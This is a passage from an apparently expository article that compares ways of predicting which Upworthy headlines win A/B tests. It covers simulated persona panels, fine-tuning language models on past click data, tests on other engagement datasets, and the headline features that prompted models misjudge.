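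## Does simulating a panel of readers help?

A persona panel works like a poll: a language model answers as ten or a thousand different readers, and the answers are averaged. A headline's CTR reflects the choices of thousands of people who differ in age, politics and interests. A model that answers only once, without a persona, may miss what draws some of them, so the panel's average could come closer to the real audience.

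Survey research gives the idea some support. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), personas reproduced the overall distribution of human answers better than a model with no information about the respondents, although they were often wrong about individuals. Maiorano cites an earlier project that built agents from interviews with real people. The agents matched those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it. A headline predictor needs only the overall result, so errors about individuals wouldn't matter if they cancelled out.

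But survey answers aren't clicks, and on Upworthy headlines the panel that Maiorano tested did much worse than a single generic reader.

### Ten personas against one generic reader

Maiorano's personas include a 68-year-old retiree who clicks heartwarming and nostalgic stories and a 24-year-old man on Twitter who likes contrarian takes. The prompt set the date as 2014 and the place as social media, and the generic version described the reader only as "a typical U.S. social-media news reader". Each approach produced thirty scores per headline, so neither had the advantage of averaging more answers.

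Maiorano started with 1,695 tests in which every headline had at least 3,000 impressions and kept the 190 with a clear winner. The winner had to beat every rival at a significance threshold that tightens as the number of headlines grows. In a test of four headlines there are six possible pairs, so each of the winner's leads needed a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored the headlines. Each model returned a complete set of scores for 188 tests:

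| Measure | Gemini, panel | Gemini, generic reader | GPT-4.1, panel | GPT-4.1, generic reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the best headline (top-1 accuracy) | 39.1% | 54.8% | 42.0% | 61.7% |
| Picked the worst headline | 43.4% | 47.5% | 43.1% | 52.1% |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | 0.082 | 0.336 | 0.088 | 0.345 |

Kendall's τ compares the predicted order of all the headlines in a test with the observed order. If *C* pairs of headlines are in the right order, *D* are in the wrong order and there are no ties, then

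*τ = (C − D) / (C + D)*

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. GPT-4.1's generic reader scored 0.345, which means it put about 67% of pairs in the right order. Its panel got about 54% right, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The generic reader's lead in top-1 accuracy was 15.7 points with Gemini (95% interval 7.1 to 24.0) and 19.7 points with GPT-4.1 (10.6 to 28.7). With Gemini, the generic reader gave every headline the same average score in 51 tests, and Maiorano counted those as random guesses. A random guess is right at most half the time, so the generic reader's accuracy on the other tests must have been higher than its overall 54.8%.

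Maiorano doesn't give a guessing rate for the 190 tests. They belong to a larger set of 399, chosen with a looser screen, where a random pick would be right 30.4% of the time. In a separate run with Gemini on that larger set, the panel scored 34.6% and the generic reader 49.2%. The panel's interval runs from 29.8% to 39.1%, so it may have been no better than guessing. The gap between the panel and the generic reader was smaller when the task was to find the worst headline, and with both models that gap could be due to chance. An editor who only wanted to discard the weakest draft would lose less accuracy by using the panel than one who wanted to pick the best.

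### Does the result hold up?

Some of the 190 tests ran while the archive's randomization was faulty. Without them, the generic reader's lead in top-1 accuracy was 11.4 points with Gemini and 22.4 with GPT-4.1, and both intervals still exclude zero. With Gemini, its lead in rank correlation fell from 0.222 to 0.157 on the tests where both approaches produced a ranking, and the interval (−0.030 to 0.346) includes zero. The evidence for the generic reader's advantage is therefore stronger for picking winners than for ranking all the headlines.

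Maiorano had already looked at the outcomes of these tests before running the main experiment, so the experiment is exploratory. Earlier runs on other parts of the archive also favored the generic reader. In the largest, which covered 1,866 tests, a rank correlation that ignores ties was 0.070 for the panel and 0.393 for the generic reader. The generic reader also did better with all three Gemini models that Maiorano tried. These runs have incomplete records, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

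The panel did better on Reddit data, which covered images that users had posted several times in the same forum under different titles. In about 600 groups of such posts, the panel picked the title with the highest share of upvotes 40.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader. Yet both rankings had almost no correlation with the real one (−0.009 for the panel and −0.026 for the generic reader). Ties might explain this. When scores were equal, the analysis counted the title that came first in the file as the pick, so the file's order could have decided many of the generic reader's picks. Reddit users also didn't post the titles at random times, and the data measured upvotes rather than clicks.

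The main experiment has other weaknesses that affect both approaches. The prompts described someone on social media, whereas the tests ran on Upworthy's own pages. The prompts also left out the images, and some tests may have compared different images along with different headlines. These problems probably lowered both scores, but they don't readily explain why the panel scored lower.

Maiorano tested only one panel, with one wording of the prompt, and nobody checked whether its personas represent Upworthy's audience. Maiorano also didn't vary the demographic details and the role-play separately, so it's unclear why the panel made predictions worse. A different panel might not have the same effect.

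### Personas fitted to past clicks

Jung and An tested a panel that learns from earlier results. They sorted past Upworthy pairs into eight clusters by headline content. For each cluster, Sonnet 5.5 read pairs with the winners marked and wrote a persona describing the kind of reader whose clicks would have produced those winners. When a persona judged a new pair, its prompt included eight solved examples from its cluster.

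The personas also don't have equal votes. Persona *k* gets a weight *wₖ* that depends on the pair it is judging:

*wₖ ∝ exp(aₖ + b · cos(x, mₖ))*

Here *x* is the embedding of the new pair, *mₖ* is the center of the persona's cluster, and the cosine measures how similar they are. The constant *aₖ* gives some personas more weight on every pair, and *b* sets how much similarity counts. Jung and An fitted these numbers, along with an error rate for each persona, to 800 past pairs. Maiorano's personas were described before there were any results to learn from, and each counted equally on every headline.

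The fitted mixture was right on 71.0% of 600 pairs (95% interval 67.5% to 74.7%). A single answer from Opus 5.5, with no persona or examples, was right on 70.2%. The examples may account for the mixture's score, because Sonnet reached 69.5% on almost the same pairs when Jung and An gave it ten similar past results and no persona. The mixture's 1.5-point lead over Sonnet is well within sampling error. Fitting seems to avoid the damage that Maiorano found, but there is little evidence that the personas themselves improve accuracy.

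### Agents built from shoppers' records

In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Amazon researchers built a panel from real customers' anonymized shopping histories. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the histories into 935 profiles, with inferred age and income, spending habits and interests. The model then played each shopper and rated screenshots of both versions of a marketing element from 1 to 10.

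The researchers compared the predictions with 40 past A/B tests, half of which measured CTR and half subscriptions. They had started with more than 90 and left out those with ambiguous results. The number of correct predictions depended heavily on what the model knew about the shoppers:

| Information given to the model | CTR tests right | Subscription tests right |
|---|---|---|
| 935 full shopper profiles | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
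| The same 935 shoppers, demographics only | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| One generic shopper, asked once | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| No persona, asked once | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The researchers report these results as accuracies of 0.75 and 0.80. Coin flips would get at least 15 of 20 right about 2% of the time. But the researchers tried four ways of asking on the same tests and picked the best, and the other three got 8 or 9 of the CTR tests right. The best of four independent sets of coin flips would reach 15 about 8% of the time. The appendix also gives CTR accuracies of both 0.70 and 0.80 for what appears to be the same setup, so a difference of one or two tests means little.

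The comparison with no persona is also uneven, because it compares 935 answers with one. Averaging many answers can help even if the personas are irrelevant. Panel size alone wasn't enough here, though, because the demographics-only panel was just as large and got 19 of 40 right. The shoppers' purchase and browsing histories seem to have mattered, at least for subscriptions. The evidence is weaker for CTR, where personas built from film reviews got 13 of 20 right, two fewer than those built from the platform's own customers.

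Hut and Masoero (2026) ran a larger test in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* and were more cautious about the result. They simulated 67 past marketing comparisons, all measuring CTR, with 1,000 agents for each. Each agent represented a real customer from the original experiment and judged both versions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of cases, or about 47 of 67.

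A coin flip would get 50%. Always predicting that the new version wins would get 57%, because the new version did better in 38 of the 67 tests. The agents also leaned towards the new version, which raises their score without any insight into a particular test. Hut and Masoero conclude that the agreement is not clear evidence that the agents can tell which version will win.

They also estimate that two runs of the same real experiment would agree on the direction only 69% of the time. Many of the recorded outcomes are therefore unreliable, and 67 noisy tests can't distinguish modest skill from a tendency to answer yes. The simulation had not necessarily reached the highest possible score, because by the reasoning used earlier for repeated headline tests, 69% agreement would let a perfect predictor score anywhere from 69% to about 81%.

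Personas made a bigger difference in *SimGym* (2026), where agents browsed 50 online shops and the researchers compared changes in their add-to-cart rates with those of human shoppers. Agents given a full shopper profile and a shopping goal matched the direction of the human change in 77% of shops, compared with 51% for agents given only a product to look for. A profile can affect how an agent searches, compares prices and decides whether to buy.

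None of these studies tested news headlines. Their method would also be hard to apply to the Upworthy archive, which has no data on individual readers to build profiles from.

Taylor (2025) did use headlines in an informal experiment, *I Cloned 2,000 Hacker News Users to Predict Viral Posts*, which created 1,903 personas from the comments of users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The personas judged stories posted on a single day, half of which had reached the front page, and were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Unlike in an A/B test, the headlines belonged to different stories and were not randomly assigned to readers. Early votes also push a story up the page, where more people see it. Two posts about the release of Google's Gemma 3 model got 4 and 1,324 votes. Taylor, who runs a company that sells audience simulations, reports no score for the same model without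 personas.

### Why might a panel do worse than one reader?

The explanations for Maiorano's result are still hypotheses. One is that a model given a short demographic description reproduces a stereotype, drawing on what people write about a "60-year-old man" rather than on what such men click. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that profiles written with known demographics tended to open by listing them, and suggests that such profiles may reflect less of the person's actual behavior.

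Richer descriptions don't necessarily fix this. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart personas were in a model's internal representations. In one model, the average distance fell by nearly 60% as they added education, decision style and background to age and gender. On marketing prediction tasks, personas with only age and gender averaged 61.8% accuracy, against 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts. This conflicts with the shopping study, where demographics alone did badly, so the right amount of detail may depend on the task. Similarity between personas also can't fully explain the panel's result. If all ten had behaved like the same ordinary reader, the panel should have done about as well as the generic reader, but it did worse.

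Averaging could be lowering the panel's accuracy if a few personas with extreme scores outweigh the rest. Hut and Masoero found that their agents reacted more strongly to differences between versions than real customers did. Maiorano tried six ways of combining the panel's scores, including voting methods that use only each persona's ranking. The median did best, with 39.3% top-1 accuracy against 34.8% for the mean, as one would expect if extreme scores were a problem. But dropping the highest and lowest scores before averaging didn't help, and no method came near the generic reader's 49.2%. Most of the error was probably already in the individual personas' answers.

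*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that persona prompts work better when people largely agree than when their opinions diverge. If that holds for headlines, a simulated panel would help least when differences between readers decide the result, which is when it should be most useful.

A simpler explanation may be that the panel followed its persona descriptions and marked down clickbait-style headlines that real readers clicked. Five of Maiorano's ten personas are described as distrusting or being tired of hype, clickbait or viral formats. Only one is said to like headlines that withhold a fact to make people curious, a style Upworthy was famous for. The winners that the generic reader found and the panel missed include "Did These Words Really Come Out Of Conan's Mouth?" and "10 Amazing International Photos That Will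 Give You Some Perspective". Maiorano kept the raw responses from the main experiment, so someone could reanalyze them without the five skeptical personas and measure how much of the gap remains.

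## How much does training on past clicks add?

Training on past test results raises accuracy far more than any known prompt change. Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B without chat training, which of two headlines it would click. It picked the winner in 53.7% of their 2,892 test pairs. After fine-tuning on earlier Upworthy tests, it picked the winner in 85.8% of pairs on the same question. Opus 5.5, the best prompted model, got 72.1%.

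The gain depends partly on how much of each test result the training method uses. In the water-supply test, for example, the three headlines drew 15, 19 and 34 clicks from about 2,700 impressions each.

### From embeddings to click shares

The method that takes the least compute leaves the language model unchanged and fits a linear model to headline embeddings, usually to the difference between two of them. Count Bayesie's *Replacing an A/B Test with GPT*, a 2023 blog post, explains this with a toy example in which three numbers describe each headline: its word count, whether it has an emoji and whether it ends with an exclamation mark. Subtracting the second headline's numbers from the first's might give (−4, −1, 0), which means the first is four words shorter, lacks the second's emoji and matches it on the exclamation mark. The linear model converts a weighted sum of these differences into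 a probability that the first headline wins. Real embeddings have far more numbers, most of which have no simple meaning.

Count Bayesie's model, which used embeddings from OpenAI's GPT-3, picked the winner in 87% of pairs, but it was evaluated only on pairs where the winner was almost certain. Jung and An trained their version on the clearest pair from each past test. The water-supply test, for example, would contribute only the Yoko Ono headline's win over the plain one.

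The other four methods fine-tune the language model. In CTR regression, the model reads one headline and learns to output its click-through rate. Ye and colleagues used the raw rate as the target. Jung and An used the logarithm of the ratio of clicks to non-clicks, with a small correction for low counts, and subtracted the average for the test. Their targets for the water-supply headlines would be −0.34, −0.10 and +0.44.

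In pair classification, the model reads two headlines and learns to answer "A" or "B". Jung and An used every pair with a significant difference, in both orders, which gave nearly 34,000 examples. The training data therefore leaves out the Yoko Ono headline's lead over the runner-up, which just missed significance, and a narrow significant win counts the same as a huge one.

Share matching keeps the size of each win. The model reads up to eight headlines from a test, labeled with letters, and a question about which one readers clicked most. Training adjusts the probability it gives each letter to match that headline's share of the summed click rates. In the water-supply test, the target shares are 22%, 29% and 49%. If *qⱼ* is the observed share of headline *j* and *pⱼ* is the model's probability, training minimizes

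*KL(q‖p) = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ)*

This quantity is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows the more they differ. Jung and An adapted the method from research on training models to match the spread of survey answers.

### Fitting the counts

The fifth method, which Jung and An designed themselves, works directly with clicks and impressions. The model reads one headline and a question about whether a reader would click it. The headline's score *s* is the extent to which the model favors "click" over "skip" as the next word. The predicted click rate is

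*r = sigmoid(a + s)*, where *sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

Here *a* is the appeal of the story, which all headlines in the test share. If *a* is −4.6, a headline with a score of 0 has a predicted CTR of 1.0% and one with a score of 0.2 has 1.2%. For a more appealing story, with *a* at −3.9, the predicted CTRs for the same two scores are 2.0% and 2.4%.

The binomial likelihood measures how well these rates fit the data. It treats each impression as a separate chance *r* of a click. If headline *j* in test *i* got *cᵢⱼ* clicks from *nᵢⱼ* impressions, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

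*L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [cᵢⱼ log rᵢⱼ + (nᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ) log(1 − rᵢⱼ)]*

Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize *L*. Large tests have more influence than small ones, and a headline's rate counts for less when it is based on few impressions.

Without a separate *a* for each test, a model could attribute a story's appeal to its headline. Another Upworthy test included the headline "Hey Dude. If You Have An Older Brother, There's A Bigger Chance You're Gay". It lost badly, with a CTR of 1.0%, yet that is higher than the 0.7% of the runner-up in the water-supply test. A model fitted to raw rates would learn that the "Hey Dude" headline was better written than that runner-up. But its story may have interested more people, or its test may have run on a better day. Random assignment makes headlines comparable only within a test. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*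 (2024) describes the general danger that a model may learn a false link between text and response when something other than the text affects the response.

A separate *a* for each test removes this credit. If every score in a test rises by the same amount, the best-fitting *a* falls by that amount and the predicted rates stay the same, so only differences between headlines for the same story can improve the fit. The language model doesn't have to learn *a*, because at each training step a program holds the scores fixed, finds the value of *a* that best fits the test's clicks, and then updates the model.

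The drawback is that the model can't predict the CTR of a headline for a new story, since nobody knows the story's *a* before readers have seen it. It can still rank that story's headlines, because they all share the same *a*.

Hagar and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in their Chartbeat study by dividing each headline's CTR by the average for its test. It is unclear how much accuracy such corrections add. When Jung and An retrained their model with one *a* for all tests, its accuracy fell by 34.4 points, but the training never converged, which could explain most of the fall.

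### Which method works best?

Jung and An's training data contained 7,537 sets of headlines, all from before October 2014. The headlines within each set had the same story, image and lead paragraph. All four fine-tuning methods started from the same 8B model, and each training run took 43 to 79 minutes on one Apple computer.

| Method | What it learns from | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with a linear model | Winner of the clearest pair in each test | 74.7% |
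| CTR regression | Each headline's click rate relative to the test average | 82.7% |
| Pair classification | Winner of every significant pair | 85.5% |
| Share matching | Each headline's share of the click rates | 86.5% |
| Count fitting | Clicks and impressions | 87.4% |

The fine-tuning methods came in the same order on top-1 accuracy, from 43.4% for regression to 47.0% for count fitting, where guessing gets 25.1%.

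The last step in the table may not be a real improvement. Jung and An preregistered the comparison between count fitting and the best of the other methods, recording the test and its rules before running it. The gain was 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.0, so it was not significant. They then repeated the training twice with different random starting points. The run in the table was the best of count fitting's three, and the average gain was only 0.4 points. A later analysis of all 38,931 pairs, including the close ones, found a significant gain of 0.85 points, but it was not preregistered and used only the first run. Any advantage from counts is probably less than one point.

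The mathematics suggests why the two methods do almost equally well. When click rates are low and every headline in a test gets the same number of impressions, choosing the best *a* turns the test's log-likelihood into approximately

*−C · KL(q‖p) + constant*

where *C* is the test's total number of clicks and *p* is now the set of shares that the scores imply. Count fitting is then almost the same as share matching, except that tests with more clicks count for more. Upworthy's impressions were nearly equal within each test, so the two methods had little room to differ.

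Accuracy fell by 1.9 points (interval 0.9 to 3.0) when Jung and An kept the rest of the count method but told the model only which headline in each pair had the higher click rate, not by how much. This version was about as accurate as pair classification.

Regression probably trails because its target, a headline's rate relative to the test average, depends on rival headlines that aren't in the model's input. The same headline would get a higher target against weak rivals than against strong ones. Count fitting also scores headlines one at a time, but *a* can adjust for the strength of the whole set.

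### Does the gain come from the model or the clicks?

A click-trained model doesn't need to be large. With count fitting, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% accuracy, about four points below the 8B version and 11 points above Opus 5.5. Jung and An trained it three times, and its accuracy was never below 82.5%. They also divided the test pairs into 14 overlapping subsets by month, click-rate gap and headline format, and the small model beat Opus by at least 8.4 points in every subset. Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters reached 84.9%. The 8B Qwen model was only 0.4 points more accurate than the 4B version, a difference that could be chance.

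Much of the useful information is already in the language model before any training on clicks. Jung and An left the 8B model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the numbers it computes internally for each headline. The classifier got 81.3% of pairs right, closing more than half the gap between ordinary sentence embeddings (74.7%) and share matching (86.5%).

The model's answers contain much less of that information. In another run, the classifier was given only how strongly the 8B model preferred each headline when asked which it would click and which got the higher CTR. Trained on the same past results, it reached 56.1%. This suggests that before fine-tuning, the model can represent the differences that predict clicks but makes little use of them when it answers, which helps explain why better prompts have gained so little and why fine-tuning a small part of the model gains so much.

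### How many past tests does a publisher need?

Jung and An retrained two of their predictors on random parts of the data:

| Share of training data | Share matching | Embeddings with a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 77.8% | 73.6% |
| One half | 84.5% | 74.4% |
| All | 86.5% | 74.7% |

Fine-tuning gains more from extra data than the linear model does, but with diminishing returns. Going from a quarter of the training data to half added 6.7 points, and using all of it added another 2.0. The linear model improved little after the first quarter. Ye and colleagues saw a similarly slow rise with their embedding method, from about 44% top-1 accuracy to 46% when they trained on three and a half times as many tests.

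Even a quarter of the data was 1,884 sets of headlines. A site that ran one test a day would need five years to collect that many, and the median site in Hagar and colleagues' Chartbeat data had 19 tests. Most publishers would therefore have to use a predictor trained on other sites' readers. The Upworthy results all come from one site, so they can't show how well that would work.

The Chartbeat study did train one model on many sites. Its 61% accuracy on two-headline tests is far below the Upworthy figures, but the method was also much older. It averaged the embeddings of a headline's words, so word order didn't affect that part of the input. The low score could come from the method, the mix of audiences or both.

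### New formats and old data

A predictor might fail when headline styles change. To test this, Jung and An removed every training pair that contained a certain format and graded the models on test pairs that had it. The last row of the table covers the long time gap again (training pairs from the first half of 2013, test pairs from 2015) and adds the result for regression.

| Left out of training | Test pairs | Change, embeddings | Change, CTR regression |
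|---|---|---|---|
| Question marks | 725 | −0.6 points | 0.0 |
| Digits | 935 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Quotations | 325 | −2.8 | +1.2 |
| First person | 687 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| Everything after late June 2013 | 1,107 | −3.3 | −4.1 |

None of the four format changes is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The models don't seem to need examples of a format to judge headlines that use it. However, the test could easily miss a drop of two points, or of four points for quotations. It is also a mild test of a new style, because the same newsroom wrote all the headlines for the same audience.

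Both methods did significantly worse when trained only on old data. For embeddings, an earlier comparison showed that much of the loss came from having fewer examples. Jung and An didn't run that comparison for regression, but the old period had only 882 pairs, against 4,928 in the full training data. Share matching lost 8.7 points when its training data shrank to a quarter, so the smaller sample could account for the whole 4.1-point drop.

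### Why do studies disagree about fine-tuning?

In Jung and An's results, every fine-tuned model beat the embedding method by at least eight points. Ye and colleagues found almost no difference in top-1 accuracy. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B reached 46.86% and OpenAI embeddings reached 46.28%, a gap of about 19 tests out of 3,263. Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models*, found that embeddings did better, scoring 42.79% against 35.70% for a fine-tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters.

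Part of the explanation is the choice of embeddings. Ye and colleagues tried several with the same linear model:

| Source of the embeddings | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 256 numbers | 46.28% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.78% |
| BERT, a Google model from 2018 | 42.32% |
| Word2Vec, a 2013 method that ignores context | 41.07% |

Fine-tuned Llama beat Llama's own embeddings by four points but only tied with OpenAI's embeddings, which were better. Jung and An compared their fine-tuned models with a small open embedding model, which made the advantage of fine-tuning look larger. When they used the 8B model's internal representations instead, the gap between the linear classifier and the fine-tuned regression was only 1.4 points.

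Differences in training may also matter. Ye and colleagues trained on raw CTR, so their Llama had to learn which stories were popular as well as which headlines were good, and a story's popularity can't help pick a winner within a test. They also trained only 1.7 million parameters, compared with about 44 million in Jung and An's runs. Jung and An also trained a version on raw CTR, but they left its results for a supplement they plan to release with their code. Neither study reports a run that changed only the number of trained parameters, so it's unclear how much each choice matters.

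The low score that Sirsat and colleagues report for fine-tuning is harder to explain. They call their data proprietary, but it is probably the Upworthy test set that Ye and colleagues used. It has exactly the same number of tests, 3,263, and its name includes "lola". If so, the fine-tuned model scored less than three percentage points above the reported guessing rate of 33.0%.

They blame the model's size, among other things, but size can't be the whole reason, since a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen did well with count fitting. Their model also had a less informative task. It read all the headlines in a test and learned to write the winner's label, with no information about how close the others came. The task can't be the whole reason either, because Ye and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of task through OpenAI's service and got 48.82%, their highest score. Running it on the test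 set cost $71.77.

A large model may be able to learn from such limited feedback while a small one can't. In about 2% of tests, the small Qwen chose an option that didn't exist, such as "Option 5" when there were three. Even if it had got all of those right, its accuracy would have stayed below 38%. Sirsat and colleagues don't report how many tests they trained on or for how long, so too little training is another possible cause. Their result is evidence against one way of fine-tuning a small model, but only weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

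Cost matters little to a publisher choosing between the methods. Ye and colleagues paid $0.29 to embed all 77,245 headlines and about $3 to rent the hardware for fine-tuning. The embedding method is easier to set up, but fine-tuning is more accurate if the publisher has thousands of past tests and trains on the size of each win.

### Does training help outside headline tests?

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behavior. For news clicks, they used MIND, a record of article lists that Microsoft News showed its users in 2019. The task was to pick the one article a user clicked from up to five. For watch time, they used KuaiRand, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The task was to tell from the captions which of two videos shown to the same user on the same day the user watched to the end or for more than about 18 seconds. For likes, they used MicroLens, from another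 video platform, and asked whether a video was in the top or bottom quarter by likes per view.

They trained the 8B model separately on each dataset and compared it with Sonnet 5.5, which they only prompted. In some runs, both models also received a list of what the user had recently clicked or watched:

| Task | Guessing | Sonnet, text only | Trained 8B, text only | Sonnet with history | Trained 8B with history |
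|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News clicks, 1,000 lists | 22.1% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| Watch time, 1,000 pairs | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| Likes per view, 942 videos | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% | – | – |

For predicting news clicks, showing the models the user's last ten clicked headlines helped far more than training did, adding about nine points for both models. The trained model's small lead disappeared on 3,000 new lists, where it scored 38.1% and Sonnet scored 38.6%. The articles in a list are about different subjects, so the user's interests probably decide most of the choice, whereas in a headline test the subject is fixed and only the wording varies. Click history didn't help Sonnet at all in predicting which article had the highest click rate among all users.

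Neither model could predict watch time well. The 8B model was still close to guessing after training on 20,000 pairs, perhaps because the models were given only the caption, and whether someone keeps watching depends mostly on the video itself. Adding a user's viewing history raised Sonnet's accuracy by about six points but did almost nothing for the 8B model, so the training apparently failed to teach it to use that history.

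Training brought a large gain over prompting only on likes, about 11 points when the models saw just a video's title and category. The gain grew when Jung and An added written descriptions of four frames from each video. The trained model rose to 79.1%, while Sonnet stayed at 61.7%. On 200 new videos, the trained model led by 78% to 58% with descriptions and by nine points with titles alone, though the nine-point lead was not quite significant after correction.

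Some of that success may have little to do with the appeal of the text. A formula that used only a video's length got 68.6% right, close to the trained model's 71.8% from titles. The trained model still clearly beat the formula on videos matched for length, so it had learned something besides length. But the platform's recommendation system chose who saw each video, so a high rate of likes can partly reflect a well-chosen audience. A model trained on this data can't separate that effect from the video's appeal.

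## Which features of headlines do the models misjudge?

Prompted models overrate headlines that contain a question. At Upworthy, a headline with a question mark usually lost to one without. When asked which headline it would click, Qwen3-8B-Base chose the question more often than not. Opus 5.5 leaned against questions, but less strongly than readers did. The Qwen model avoided this mistake after training on clicks. For most other features, the evidence of misjudgment is weaker.

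### What moved clicks at Upworthy

In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) used text-analysis tools to measure cues in Upworthy headlines, such as grammar and emotional content. They had people check that the measurements captured the intended qualities, then tested which cues changed click-through rates. Wording affected clicks, but earlier research and industry advice did not reliably predict whether a given cue would increase or reduce them. A model that has learned this conventional wisdom could therefore make confident but wrong predictions.

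Negative words are the best-known case. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 53,699 headlines from 12,448 tests. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised CTR by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Words linked to sadness increased clicks, while words linked to joy or fear reduced them. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of a click by about 4%.

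The finding that positive words reduce clicks depends on how positivity is measured. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced it with the sentiment dictionary, along with the finding that negative words increase clicks. When they had two language models rate the sentiment instead, negativity still increased clicks, but positivity no longer reduced them.

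Writing numbers in digits has a larger effect. *News is better "24/7" than "twenty-four/seven"*, apparently an early version of a 2026 paper by Ellen Peters and colleagues, compared headlines that had at least one number in digits with headlines that had none. Digits raised clicks by 5.2% at Upworthy and 3.6% at the Washington Post, after adjustment for other features.

These are relative changes to a low CTR. The average in the tests that Robertson and colleagues used was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or one extra click in 3,100 impressions. A numeral would add about two extra clicks in the same number of impressions, and neither effect alone would decide many tests.

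Both analyses include tests from the period of faulty randomization, which Matias and colleagues advise researchers to treat as not randomized. Robertson and colleagues used an unbroken run of data from January 2013 to April 2015. The numerals analysis covers 105,551 headlines, the same as the number of rows in the larger of the archive's two main releases, so it evidently excluded none of them. Banerjee and Urminsky circulated a preliminary draft in January 2021, before anyone noticed the fault, and the published abstract doesn't mention an exclusion. The investigation of the fault reported that removing the suspect tests did not materially change the causal findings that teams rechecked.

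### Comparing winners with picks

Jung and An looked for features that models weigh differently from readers. For each of the 2,892 test pairs, all from after the faulty period, they calculated how headlines A and B differed on each feature. For question marks, the difference is +1 if only A has one, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. For length, it is the difference in word count. They then correlated each feature's differences with the actual winners, and separately with each model's picks.

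A positive correlation means that headlines with more of the feature tend to win, or that the model tends to pick them:

| Feature | Actual winner | Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | Opus 5.5, prompted | Qwen3-8B-Base, click-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.174 | +0.075 | −0.072 | −0.165 |
| Digits | +0.111 | +0.070 | +0.121 | +0.117 |
| Length in words | +0.118 | +0.151 | +0.171 | +0.160 |
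| First person ("I", "me", "my") | +0.109 | +0.048 | +0.064 | +0.106 |
| Negation | +0.035 | −0.054 | +0.002 | +0.044 |

The click-trained model here is the pair classifier from the previous section. It and the prompted Qwen were both asked which headline they would click, while Opus was asked to predict which headline got the higher CTR.

The actual results for digits and length agree with the larger studies. Negation means words such as "not", which differ from the negative words that Robertson and colleagues counted. Jung and An didn't test the effect of negative sentiment, which is the best-documented effect in the archive, so we can't tell from their results whether models misjudge it. They also tested "you" and "your" and a measure of emphasis, but neither had a clear effect on clicks.

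A correlation of −0.174 sounds small, partly because most pairs contain no question mark. If the two headlines differ on a feature in a share *s* of pairs, and the headline that has the feature wins a share *w* of those, the correlation is approximately

*r ≈ √s × (2w − 1)*

In about a quarter of the pairs (725), at least one headline has a question mark. Assuming that only one headline has it in nearly all of these pairs, the headline with the question mark won about 33% of the time. The prompted Qwen picked it 57% of the time, Opus 43% and the click-trained Qwen 34%. Any pairs in which both headlines have one would push the true percentages further from 50%.

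The figures don't isolate the effect of the punctuation. Upworthy randomly assigned readers to headlines, but its writers chose the words, and a writer who turns a statement into a question usually changes much else in the headline. In the earlier experiment, predictors that had never seen a question mark in training judged question headlines about as well as before, so they must have relied on other differences between the headlines.

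### Could random mistakes explain the gap?

An inaccurate predictor will show weaker correlations than the real results even if it has no bias about any feature. Suppose a model is right with probability *a*, and its mistakes have nothing to do with question marks. Its pick then matches the winner in a share *a* of pairs and is the opposite in the rest, so

*correlation with the pick = (2a − 1) × correlation with the winner*

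At 100% accuracy the two correlations are equal, and at 50% the correlation with the pick is zero. In between, it is weaker than the actual correlation but has the same sign. Chance in a finite sample could still reverse the sign of a very small correlation, but not one as large as Qwen's.

The prompted Qwen picked the winner in 53.7% of pairs. If its mistakes had been random, the correlation between question marks and its picks would have been −0.013. The actual correlation was +0.075, with an interval that excludes zero. The model favoured question headlines, or the wording that goes with them, even though these headlines tended to lose.

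By this standard, however, Opus has no particular bias toward question headlines. Random mistakes at its 72.1% accuracy would produce a value of −0.077, and its actual value was −0.072. This near match means that Opus was about equally accurate whether the question headline won or lost.

Jung and An use a stricter standard for their main test because real predictors don't make mistakes at random. A predictor trained on text learns common cues and relies on them in doubtful cases. Their embedding classifier was right on 74.7% of pairs, not far above Opus, yet its question-mark correlation was −0.161, almost as strong as the real one. If its mistakes had been random, the correlation would have been −0.086 at the same accuracy.

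The test therefore takes the classifier's picks and reverses some at random until its accuracy falls to that of the prompted model. Matching Opus requires reversing about 5% of the picks, and matching Qwen about 43%. The question is then whether the prompted model's correlation differs from that of the weakened classifier by more than sampling error. Working from the published correlations gives these benchmarks for Opus:

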